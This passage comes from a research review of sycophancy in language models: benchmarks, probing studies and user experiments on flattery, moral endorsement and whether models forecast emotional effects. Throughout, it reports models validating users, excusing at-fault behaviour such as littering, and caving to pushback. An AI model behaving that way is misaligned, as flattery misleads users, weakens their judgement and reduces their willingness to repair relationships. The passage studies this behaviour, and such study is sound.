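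The researchers gave eight models from 2023 to 2025 a set of 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered. GPT-4o labelled each answer. On a sample of 150 answers for each measure, its labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
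| Suggestions that change little | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

One study measured moral endorsement on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In half of the posts, the top comment had found the writer at fault, and the models excused 42% of these writers on average. One of them had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

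Replies like that certainly protect the user's self-image, but the rates don't show that a model inferred what that self-image was. GPT-4o used indirect language in 98% of its answers. A behaviour that occurs almost every time can hardly depend on who is asking, so habit explains it well. The human replies used for comparison also came from strangers online, and friends might have been gentler.

Some of the variation between answers seems to come from fairly simple cues. Both models and people gave more emotional validation when the question was about a romantic relationship. When a post's writer was at fault, models were more likely to identify the fault if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to miss it if the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Which partner a post mentions doesn't reveal how the writer would take criticism, so this looks more like a learned association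 than an estimate of the writer's feelings.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, the least socially sycophantic model overall, excused only 18% of the writers at fault when it had to give a one-word verdict, but it also blamed 47% of the writers the forum had cleared. It seems to have been harsher in general and no better at telling who deserved criticism.

Cheng and colleagues also note that an earlier study of factual sycophancy ranked the models in the opposite order. It found Gemini 1.5 Flash the most sycophantic and GPT-4o the least, whereas ELEPHANT found some of the highest rates in GPT-4o. If both kinds of sycophancy came from one ability to predict what pleases people, the rankings should have been more alike. The comparison involves few models and very different tests, but it agrees with the steering and pruning results.

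Some of this behaviour might come from preference data. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three such datasets, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. The two groups didn't clearly differ in the other two behaviours the researchers measured in these datasets, advising little change and accepting the user's framing.

### Rates in newer models

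Nearly all of the ELEPHANT figures above come from models that developers have since replaced several times. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied ELEPHANT's measures to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash in *Sweet Talkers*. They wrote 300 short requests for relationship advice and reworded each one in eight ways, for example as a question or a command. In half of the versions, the user assumed they were right.

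The user's stance affected the models' replies, but whether the request was a question or a command made no systematic difference. When the researchers followed each reply with "Are you sure?", both models accepted the user's assumptions more often and were more likely to take the user's side on moral matters, though the increase on moral matters was much smaller in Gemini 3 Flash. Stance should matter more than grammar if models respond to what the user wants to hear. But a user who assumes they are right also gives the model a one-sided account of what happened, and that alone could produce a more favourable reply.

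Social sycophancy in these models is hard to measure exactly because automated judges often disagreed with human raters. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own first replies to requests phrased as questions, it marked them as accepting the user's framing 50 percentage points more often than human raters did. It also missed a lot of indirect language in GPT-5 Mini's replies. Choi and colleagues therefore used a different model to judge framing, and they had people score the moral judgements.

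Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. In the multiple-choice study, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions. The two results are compatible because the card compares Sonnet 5 with an earlier Claude model, while the study measures how readily it accepts suggestions, including correct ones.

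### Warmth, ingratiation and conflict avoidance

People flatter for different reasons, such as to comfort a friend, win favour or avoid an argument. If a model's activations reflected such differences, that would suggest the model responds to something about the user beyond the claim they make.

In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for these differences in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They wrote 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree. In one, a doctor praises Sarah, a patient who has doubts about her treatment but worries that mentioning them would spoil the doctor's good opinion of her. The model had to reply as someone who values harmony, someone who seeks approval, someone who fears conflict, or someone balanced and honest.

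The three agreeable characters sounded much alike. As Sarah, all of them thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the treatment. A judge model read replies from these three characters, the honest one and a strongly anti-sycophantic one. It identified the character correctly 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but recognised the conflict-avoiding character only 18.7% of the time. A simple probe on the activations, however, could tell the characters apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

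That alone isn't surprising, because each character had a different written description, which the probe could have been detecting. The researchers therefore wrote 80 more situations with no assigned character. Some involved a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, some a chance of promotion or recognition, and some an angry person who might retaliate. The rest were neutral. A new probe on layer 18 distinguished the three kinds of pressure with 96.7% accuracy.

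This removes the character descriptions but leaves a similar problem, because each kind of pressure has its own distinctive wording. A probe could succeed by distinguishing text about an anxious friend from text about an angry boss, whether or not the model was preparing to flatter either of them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect patterns in the text of the situations.

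A stricter check was to train the probe on the assigned characters and test it on the new situations. After an adjustment for the overall effect of having a character description, the probe was right 58% of the time at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. So being told to value harmony and facing someone who needs reassurance have partly similar effects on the model's internal activations. Some of this similarity may come from shared vocabulary, since the descriptions and the situations both deal with topics such as reassurance, recognition and backlash.

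The model also relied very little on the directions that the researchers found. They removed them and measured how much the model's predictions for the next word changed:

necessity = (D_removed − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random).

Here D_removed is the change after removing the directions for one kind of sycophancy, D_random is the change after removing the same number of random directions, and D_layer is the change after removing the layer's entire output. A value of 1 would mean the directions account for all of the layer's effect, and 0 would mean removing them has no more effect than removing random ones. The highest values were 0.063 for warmth, 0.012 for conflict avoidance and 0.008 for ingratiation. Finding the directions by another method raised the value for ingratiation to 0.068.

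Adding the directions to a neutral reply had a larger effect. For ingratiation, it reproduced 98% of the shift that the character description had caused. The averages for warmth and conflict avoidance were 86% and 40%, but the results varied too much between situations for these averages to be reliable. The researchers suggest that the model stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect.

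They also found that the activations for the honest character were usually closest to those for the conflict-avoiding one, and they suggest that preference training leaves models more inclined to avoid conflict than to seek approval. The evidence for this is thin, because the description of the conflict-avoiding character may simply have changed the activations least.

At most, the study shows that Gemma registers whether the other person is vulnerable, useful or threatening, which is recognition in the sense of the poem example. The probes don't test whether the model predicts that agreement would calm the angry person or comfort the anxious one.

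### An audience test for tact

The private-grader experiment could be adapted to social sycophancy, where it would be more informative. Suppose a model reviews the same clumsy poem for two poets, one who wrote it in twenty minutes for a bet and one who has worked on it for twenty years. In half of the trials, the poet will read the review. In the other half, only the editor of an anthology will read it, and the poet will never learn what it said. The instructions always ask for an honest score out of ten and comments.

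A change of audience could affect the review for reasons unrelated to either poet. Human reviewers are often blunter in confidential reports, and a model could have picked up that convention. But the convention should apply to both poets, so the useful measure is

(A_read − B_read) − (A_private − B_private),

where A is the average score for the devoted poet and B the average for the casual one. If the devoted poet's score were 2 points higher when the poets read their reviews and 0.2 points higher when they didn't, the result would be 1.8. The model would then be giving the devoted poet extra kindness mainly when she was there to receive it. If her score were 2 points higher in both conditions, the result would be 0. The mention of twenty years would be raising the score whether or not she could be hurt, as a habit would.

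The Reddit posts would allow a similar test of moral judgements. The model could give its verdict on the rubbish in the tree twice, once to the person who left it there and once to a moderator who will keep it private. If it told the moderator the person was at fault but told the person otherwise, it would be softening a judgement it was able to make. If it excused the person both times, nothing would suggest that it was holding back.

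Both tests would need checks that the model had correctly identified who would read its reply. A clear positive result would rule out the simplest explanation of flattery, that the model gives the same praise to every reader. It would not show that the model predicts how the reader will feel, because the model could have learned to be gentle with fragile readers without making such a prediction.

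## How replies affect people and whether models predict it

To check whether a model can predict how a particular reply will make someone feel, researchers need the model's prediction and a report from the person who received the reply. Few studies collect both. Many more measure how chatbot replies affect people without asking a model to predict the effect.

### Predicting how smokers rate messages

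One of the most direct tests so far concerns text messages for people who want to stop smoking. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planned to try within a month. Each had rated ten of 124 messages. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, while others encouraged accepting it without judgment. The smokers used five-point scales to rate each message's wording, how much it would help them cope with a craving, and how much it would help them quit.

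Five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted each smoker's ratings of three of the ten messages. In some versions, the model received facts about the smoker, such as age and motivation to quit, but none of the smoker's ratings. In the "digital twin" version, it also received the other seven messages and the smoker's ratings of them. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of rating.

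| Rating | Without the smoker's past ratings | With past ratings | With past ratings, counting only positive, neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 39% | 49% | 75% |
| Help with cravings | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| Help with quitting | 33% | 49% | 70% |

Past ratings therefore added 10 to 16 points. The smokers gave far more favourable ratings than unfavourable ones, so always guessing "positive" would also do fairly well, which makes the figures in the last column less impressive. But a score of 100% is unrealistic, because Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which people repeated their own choices only about 81% of the time.

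Two simple statistical methods, logistic regression and a random forest, scored between 30% and 38%. The researchers trained both on the same seven ratings per smoker but used only facts about the smoker as inputs, so each method predicted a single rating for all the messages a given smoker saw. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, repeating the rating each smoker had given most often.

That omission matters because a rating has several sources. One can write the rating that person *p* gives to message *m* as

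rating = average + gₚ + qₘ + fₚₘ,

where gₚ is how generously this person rates everything, qₘ is how good people in general find the message, and fₚₘ is how well the message suits this person in particular. Someone who has given seven messages a 4 will probably give the eighth a 4 too. A model can learn that from past ratings without any idea of how the message will affect them. To choose the best message for this smoker, it needs qₘ and fₚₘ, and gₚ makes no difference.

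There is some evidence that the models could estimate qₘ. Messages that the models predicted would be rated highly got better average ratings from the smokers than randomly chosen messages. The study doesn't separate fₚₘ from gₚ, so it is unclear how much of the gain from personal data came from predicting which messages suit which smokers.

In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages encouraging exercise that GPT-4o had written for those moments, with or without the person's scores on a personality test. Including the scores made no detectable difference to how people rated individual messages. Stable differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation in ratings, which suggests that gₚ can be large. People who saw a higher share of personality-based messages rated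 the messages better overall and reported less negative feeling. But that share depended on when the model decided to send a message, so something else about those people or their situations could explain the difference. Someone's past ratings may predict their taste in messages better than personality scores do.

None of the smokers' ratings measured emotion. A message that reminds a smoker of a failed attempt to quit might upset her but still seem helpful. Helpfulness ratings don't measure behaviour either, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, although earlier research links them to changes in smokers' beliefs and intentions.

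### Judging how a reply would feel

In another study, models did predict feelings, but the researchers compared the predictions with those of experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts and three models answered questions about the replies. One set of questions was about how far reading the reply would make the person with the problem feel, for example, understood, validated or cared for, so the answers were emotional forecasts in the sense used here.

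Agreement was good, with a median kappa across the study's 21 questions of 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. But the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions about feelings overlapped heavily, so these questions may have measured little more than an overall impression of the reply.

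Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong about how a person feels. Li and colleagues asked social media users about the emotions in their own posts and found that other readers missed most of them. A model that matches experts has learned how trained readers expect a reply to affect someone. That is useful for spotting a callous reply, but less so for people who react unusually, such as a poet who wants every fault found before midnight.

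### Feeling heard

People often respond well to what models write. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected 3,652 replies that laypeople, licensed mental health professionals and four language models wrote to people facing verbal harassment. The harassment ranged from "You're an idiot" to a message saying the person deserved to die. The researchers then showed 431 other people one of the scenarios with a reply from each kind of author, including GPT-4o.

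These readers felt more heard and more able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies than after reading human ones. On average, they rated GPT-4o's replies 5.25 for emotional validation, compared with 4.38 for laypeople's and 4.07 for professionals'. However, the readers were reading about harassment and had not recently experienced it themselves. The professionals were also writing brief answers to people they knew nothing about, which isn't how they normally work. People suggested an average of 1.3 ways of coping per reply, compared with 5.6 for the models, and that difference alone could make the models' replies seem more attentive.

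The models' replies were also very uniform. Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o score every reply for how well it took the person's perspective. Professionals' replies averaged 2.39 out of 7 for mild harassment and 2.89 for severe harassment, while the models' averaged 5.78 and 5.95. The models' scores had less room to rise, and GPT-4o may give higher scores to writing like its own. Still, the scores suggest that the models use much the same method to reply to an insult as to a death threat.

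*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that independent raters gave empathic replies by people an average of 3.71 and those by three models between 4.14 and 4.20, even though the models' replies tended to follow a template. A template that most people like will comfort most people, so its success is evidence that developers have found good wording. Habit is enough to explain that success, without the model predicting how a reader will feel.

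### Agreement in personal conflicts

A reply can please someone and also change what they do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They used a narrower measure than the ELEPHANT test, counting only replies that explicitly endorsed the user's actions. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged a writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions involving things like deception or law-breaking. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up most of the replies to general advice questions.

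The approval could be hard to notice. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

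| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source of those replies more and were about 13% more willing to return to it.

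Cheng and colleagues used disapproving replies as the comparison, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, the participant might also have been right, in which case being less willing to apologise would do no harm. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because other people had already judged the behaviour wrong.

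Whether the reply endorsed people's conduct affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its warmth made no significant difference. A model that could predict only whether its tone would seem kind would therefore miss the larger effect.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University commented on the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (*Science*, July 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with human advice. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng as saying that online judgements may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathic.

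Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, so no single human standard fits every case. They had used third parties with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often expect neutrality from AI. They got similar results with crowdworkers but left open whether close friends would agree with users more or less often than strangers do.

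Meng's objection is about how unusual the models' behaviour is, and the 49% figure could well be smaller if the models were compared with friends. The objection doesn't affect the three experiments in the same way, because they compared one kind of reply with another.

### Who the person thinks is replying

How someone feels about a reply depends partly on who they think wrote it. In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, everyone read text written by an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those participants rated the reply higher, trusted its author more and were more willing to come back. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, which suggests that flattery influenced them about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

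A 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak similarly found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect (cited in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*).

A good forecast therefore has to account for who the recipient thinks is speaking. Language models could make systematic errors here, because most of the reactions in their training text are to other people. If a model learned from those how comforting "I'm so sorry, I'm here for you" is, it would probably overestimate how comforting it is from a chatbot. None of these studies tested whether models correct for that.

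### A month of chatbot use

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how chatbot use relates to well-being over longer periods. In the randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

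The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or harmful) use. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. After adjustment for time spent, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. The adjustment complicates the comparison between voice and text, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

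People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or resulted from it.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as affectionate language or requests for support, and surveyed 4,076 users. Most conversations contained no such signs, and a disproportionate share of the signs came from a small group of heavy users. These users were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

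A trial of average users can therefore miss what the usage data show. If replies have strong emotional effects mainly on a small group, the average effect will be close to zero, and a model that predicted that average for everyone would be wrong about the people most affected. But the classifiers labelled text, and affectionate text doesn't measure how anyone felt after a reply.

### Better now or better off later

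Ibrahim and colleagues measured both immediate and later reactions. Over three weeks in 2026, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o or were in a control group with no chatbot. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Most topics involved the user considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

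After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than users of the other two versions. The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The later results were less favourable. The sycophantic version didn't make people feel more understood by others or more open to being wrong than the neutral version did. Their satisfaction with real-world social contact was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people. General emotional well-being didn't differ. The immediate benefit didn't last beyond the conversations. The harm was small, though the study lasted only three weeks. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them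 best.

Replies have a similar effect on people's certainty. In Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. If someone guesses "increases by two", a chatbot can offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule, or 2, 8, 14, which shows that the guess is wrong.

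Suppose the chatbot picks its example *d₁* to fit the user's guess, and the user treats it as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that for ideal reasoners, averaged over all the guesses they might make,

E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀),

where *h* is any possible rule and *d₀* is the original evidence. As a group, they get no closer to the truth, yet each of them grows more confident in their own guess. In the experiment, 5.9% of people found the rule with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one with instructions to confirm their guesses.

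A prediction of how a reply will make someone feel therefore needs to specify when, because her feelings on reading it can be the opposite of her feelings a month later. Liang and colleagues found a similar reversal among shoppers who liked a chatbot's advice until their purchases arrived. Tact requires predicting both reactions and judging how to weigh them. A model that could predict only the immediate reaction, and acted on that prediction, would tend to flatter.

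### Which effects models have predicted

Some evidence partially supports the claim that models can predict people's immediate reactions to replies. Models can predict smokers' ratings of messages moderately well when they know the smoker's past ratings. Their judgments of how replies would feel also match experts' opinions, and the best models on AttuneBench beat chance at picking the reply a person preferred. But these results rely on ratings, preferences and experts' opinions rather than recipients' own emotions, and none of them shows a model correctly predicting how one person would feel after each of several possible replies.

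There isn't even partial evidence that models predict the later effects of their replies. Cheng et al., Fang et al. and Ibrahim et al. all measured how chatbots affected people, but none of them report asking a model to predict those effects. A chatbot can affect people without predicting that it will. The sycophantic chatbot in the three-week experiment followed the same fixed instructions for everybody, and people still felt increasingly understood by it.

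Predicting the later effects on a particular person may also be very hard. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the main effects over the three weeks were stronger in people with fewer social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. None made a significant difference, so a model given all three facts about a user would still have had little basis for predicting whether that user would be affected more than others.

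## Designing a test of emotional forecasting

A test of emotional forecasting would compare a model's forecasts with what recipients report feeling. Most of the design work is making sure that a model can't score well without working out how recipients will feel, which existing tests allow in several ways.

### Scoring well without forecasting

A model may have already learned the test from its training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models could reproduce and score four published questionnaires on personality, values and morals. They hid the key word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". GPT-5 supplied the word 79% of the time and the average model 39%. Some of these were probably good guesses, because when asked to write out an item from its number,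 the average model came no closer to the original than a generic definition of the trait would. But the models had learned the scoring rules well. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for answers that would produce a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by at least 1.7. A model that had learned an empathy test this well could give high-scoring answers without predicting anyone's feelings.

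Scores can also depend on wording. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), superficial changes to questions in the academic exam MMLU lowered six models' accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Reasoning models seem steadier on familiar stories about beliefs. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they made no mistakes on stories about white lies and misunderstandings and had only slight trouble with sarcasm and double bluffs. Emotional forecasts would still need to be tested separately for sensitivity to wording. For example, a poet who says "This took me twenty years" should get nearly the same forecast as one who says "I began this two decades ago."

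Many tests use a second language model as the judge, and its standards may differ from people's. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a Gemini model judged supportive replies in Japanese medical conversations. Where its ratings differed most from those of human raters, it had judged the replies flawless based on formality, accurate information and suitable advice, while the people had looked for emotional validation. In *SPLIT* (2026), which covers English and Ukrainian replies, a panel of models agreed only weakly with people about empathy and not at all about cultural fit.

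Kumar and colleagues had better results with model judges, but even their human experts agreed mainly on what was visible in the text. The experts' median agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings.

Human ratings have a different weakness, because readers like a certain kind of warm language. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* divides replies into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling and giving advice. A single template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in one sample and 60% to 83% in another. It starts by restating and validating what the person said, then moves on to advice and information. If a test scores replies by how empathic an average reader finds them, a model can do well by filling in the template, for example by giving the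 poet with a midnight deadline two sentences about how brave it is to share one's work.

### Asking people how a reply comes across

Sycophancy research has often involved no human participants. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how studies measured sycophancy and found five methods: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", putting misleading keywords in a question, pairing an image with a false statement, and having another model label the replies. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. One used crowdworkers, but they rated the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest that studies without evidence of how people perceive the replies use a term like "agreeableness bias", since sycophancy implies an attempt to win someone's approval.

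Their review is short and predates the experiments in which Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how chatbots had affected them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) now also provides a questionnaire for the purpose, developed with 877 people who read conversations and rated the chatbot. Its eight items measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement.

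In the two samples that used the final scale, chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24. Obsequiousness was the exception, with no clear relation to perceived empathy, and people trusted obsequious chatbots less (−0.26 and −0.34). People evidently distinguish agreement from fawning, and counting warm phrases might not capture that difference.

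However, these people were reading someone else's conversation, and flattery may be harder to notice when it is about your own poem. Observers are also poor substitutes for the person concerned, as Li and colleagues found using labels that authors gave their own posts. A test of emotional forecasting therefore needs the recipients' own reports of how they felt.

### A simulated user with an emotion score

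Asking recipients is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, introduced a test called SAGE, whose simulated user works much like the one in RLVER, the training method described earlier:

1. A model writes a profile of the user, starting from three character traits, three sample remarks and an age. Besides a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise for something specific, the profile has rules about which kinds of reply will raise or lower this user's mood.
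2. After each reply from the model under test, the simulator considers what the reply was trying to convey and whether it served the user's goal and hidden intention. It then changes the user's emotion score, out of 100, by up to 10 points.
3. The simulator writes the user's next message to suit the new score. If the score reaches 100 or falls below 10, the user says goodbye.
4. The final emotion score is the result for that conversation, and the test averages it over 100 conversations.

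With DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 scored 31.8 and one from March 2025 scored 79.9.

Zhang and colleagues report that SAGE's scores correlate at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how understood and valued someone feels, for example by a counsellor, and at 0.79 with ratings of the conversations. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, completed the questionnaire and supplied the ratings, so these correlations don't show that SAGE agrees with human judgments. The high correlation with the questionnaire is unsurprising because DeepSeek-V3 completed it from the simulated user's private thoughts, which it had written in the same step as the emotion scores.

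The study's human evidence comes from four people who looked at 100 points in the conversations and said whether the user's score should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time, so the direction of the changes usually seems right to a reader. But they had the same information as the simulator, including the rules about what this user likes, which means they were partly checking that it had followed them. They also didn't judge how large each change should be.

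Scores depend heavily on which model simulates the user. The same ten models averaged 46.5 when DeepSeek-V3 played the user and 64.8 when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o gave credit for superficial comfort such as "Everything will be fine!" The rankings were more stable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between simulators.

### What a simulated user can't validate

SAGE can cheaply test whether a model picks up on needs that a user only hints at, but it can't show whether a real person with those needs would feel what the simulator computes. In 11 of the 100 scenarios, the user secretly wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, so a model can raise its score by saying so. A real person might find this comforting or hollow.

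Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People complained more accusingly when unhappy. GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations, and GPT-5.1 rated the service chatbot as more humanlike by 55% of the rating scale. In a small follow-up, a prompt based on these findings made some of a simulator's behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

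This gap comes from customer service conversations in which people played assigned roles, so it could be larger or smaller in emotional conversations, such as those about bereavement. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed it.

If the forecaster and the simulated user are similar models, they may make the same errors about people. The forecasts could then match the simulated user's reactions perfectly and still be wrong about how real people would react.

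### A test with real recipients

A better test might start with 300 people who each submit a poem and a short message about it. Editors would write four replies to each poem: one frank and warm, one frank and plain, one mild and warm, and one mild and plain. Frankness and warmth vary separately because otherwise a model that detects only tone would appear to predict the effect of criticism.

Some of the replies also have to be unwelcome to some people. When Hofer and colleagues had people rate messages encouraging exercise, the raters reported anger, sadness or fear so rarely that a model could have been nearly right by always predicting almost none. The editors can be frank without being cruel, and the poets would agree beforehand to receive frank replies.

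Researchers give a model a poet's message, and it predicts how she will feel after each reply, for example from −5 (much worse) to +5 (much better). They store these predictions before she reads the replies, so her reactions can't be in the model's training data. She then reads the replies and reports how she feels, and reports again a week later because her feelings may change.

When people read several replies, a list of faults in one may make the next seem kinder. Giving each person a single reply at random avoids this but doesn't show how they would have reacted to the others. A reasonable compromise is to show everyone all four replies in random order and also analyse reactions to the first reply separately. The participants and the model should all get the same information about who wrote the replies, since an AI label can make people feel less heard.

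### Predicting this person's reaction

Psychologists who study first impressions distinguish normative accuracy, seeing how someone resembles the average person, from distinctive accuracy, seeing how they differ from the average person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* gives the example of Paige, who forms an accurate impression of Tyler. She may have noticed something distinctive about him, or she may have described a typical person and been right because most people are fairly typical.

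The same thing can happen with forecasts. In this invented example, the model knows that people generally prefer mild replies:

| Poet | Frank reply: reported | Mild reply: reported | Frank reply: forecast | Mild reply: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a deadline at midnight | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Has had the poem engraved | −4 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

On average, the two poets do prefer the mild reply, by one point, so the forecasts have some normative accuracy. To measure distinctive accuracy, one removes each person's average and each reply's average:

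distinctive part = score − person's average − reply's average + overall average.

For the first poet's reaction to the frank reply, the distinctive part is 3 − 1 − (−0.5) + 0 = 2.5. For the other three reactions, it is 2.5 or −2.5. For every forecast, it is 0, because the model predicted the same thing for both poets. In the full test, researchers would correlate the distinctive parts of the forecasts with those of the reported feelings across all 300 people. Han and colleagues' study of smokers didn't isolate these individual differences.

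### Changing the forecast

To test whether the model uses its forecasts, researchers would have it choose one of the four replies to send. They should do this in a separate conversation that doesn't mention forecasts, since asking for one could lead the model to consider emotional impact when it normally wouldn't.

Researchers would then change a fact about the poet. If her poem has already been engraved, instead of being due at a deadline, the model should forecast that a frank reply will make her feel worse, and a model that uses its forecasts should become less likely to choose that reply. The test also needs unfamiliar facts, because a learned link to the word "deadline" could produce the same result. Such a link would be a less likely explanation if the model also responded correctly to a poet who has bet a friend that her poem will get the worst review of the year.

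The test should measure whether the model's choice of reply depends on its forecast, all else being equal. The model doesn't have to choose the reply with the best forecast. It can still choose frank criticism that it predicts will hurt, if the poet needs to hear it. Researchers could adapt the private-grader experiment to check whether the choice depends less on the forecast when the poet will never see the reply.

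A stricter test would look for activations in the model that predict how people will react to a reply they haven't yet read. Steering these activations should change the model's choice more than equally strong steering in random directions. The steered model should still describe the poet's situation and present mood correctly. If it doesn't, the steering may have changed something other than the forecast.

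### Separating the forecast from a positive tone

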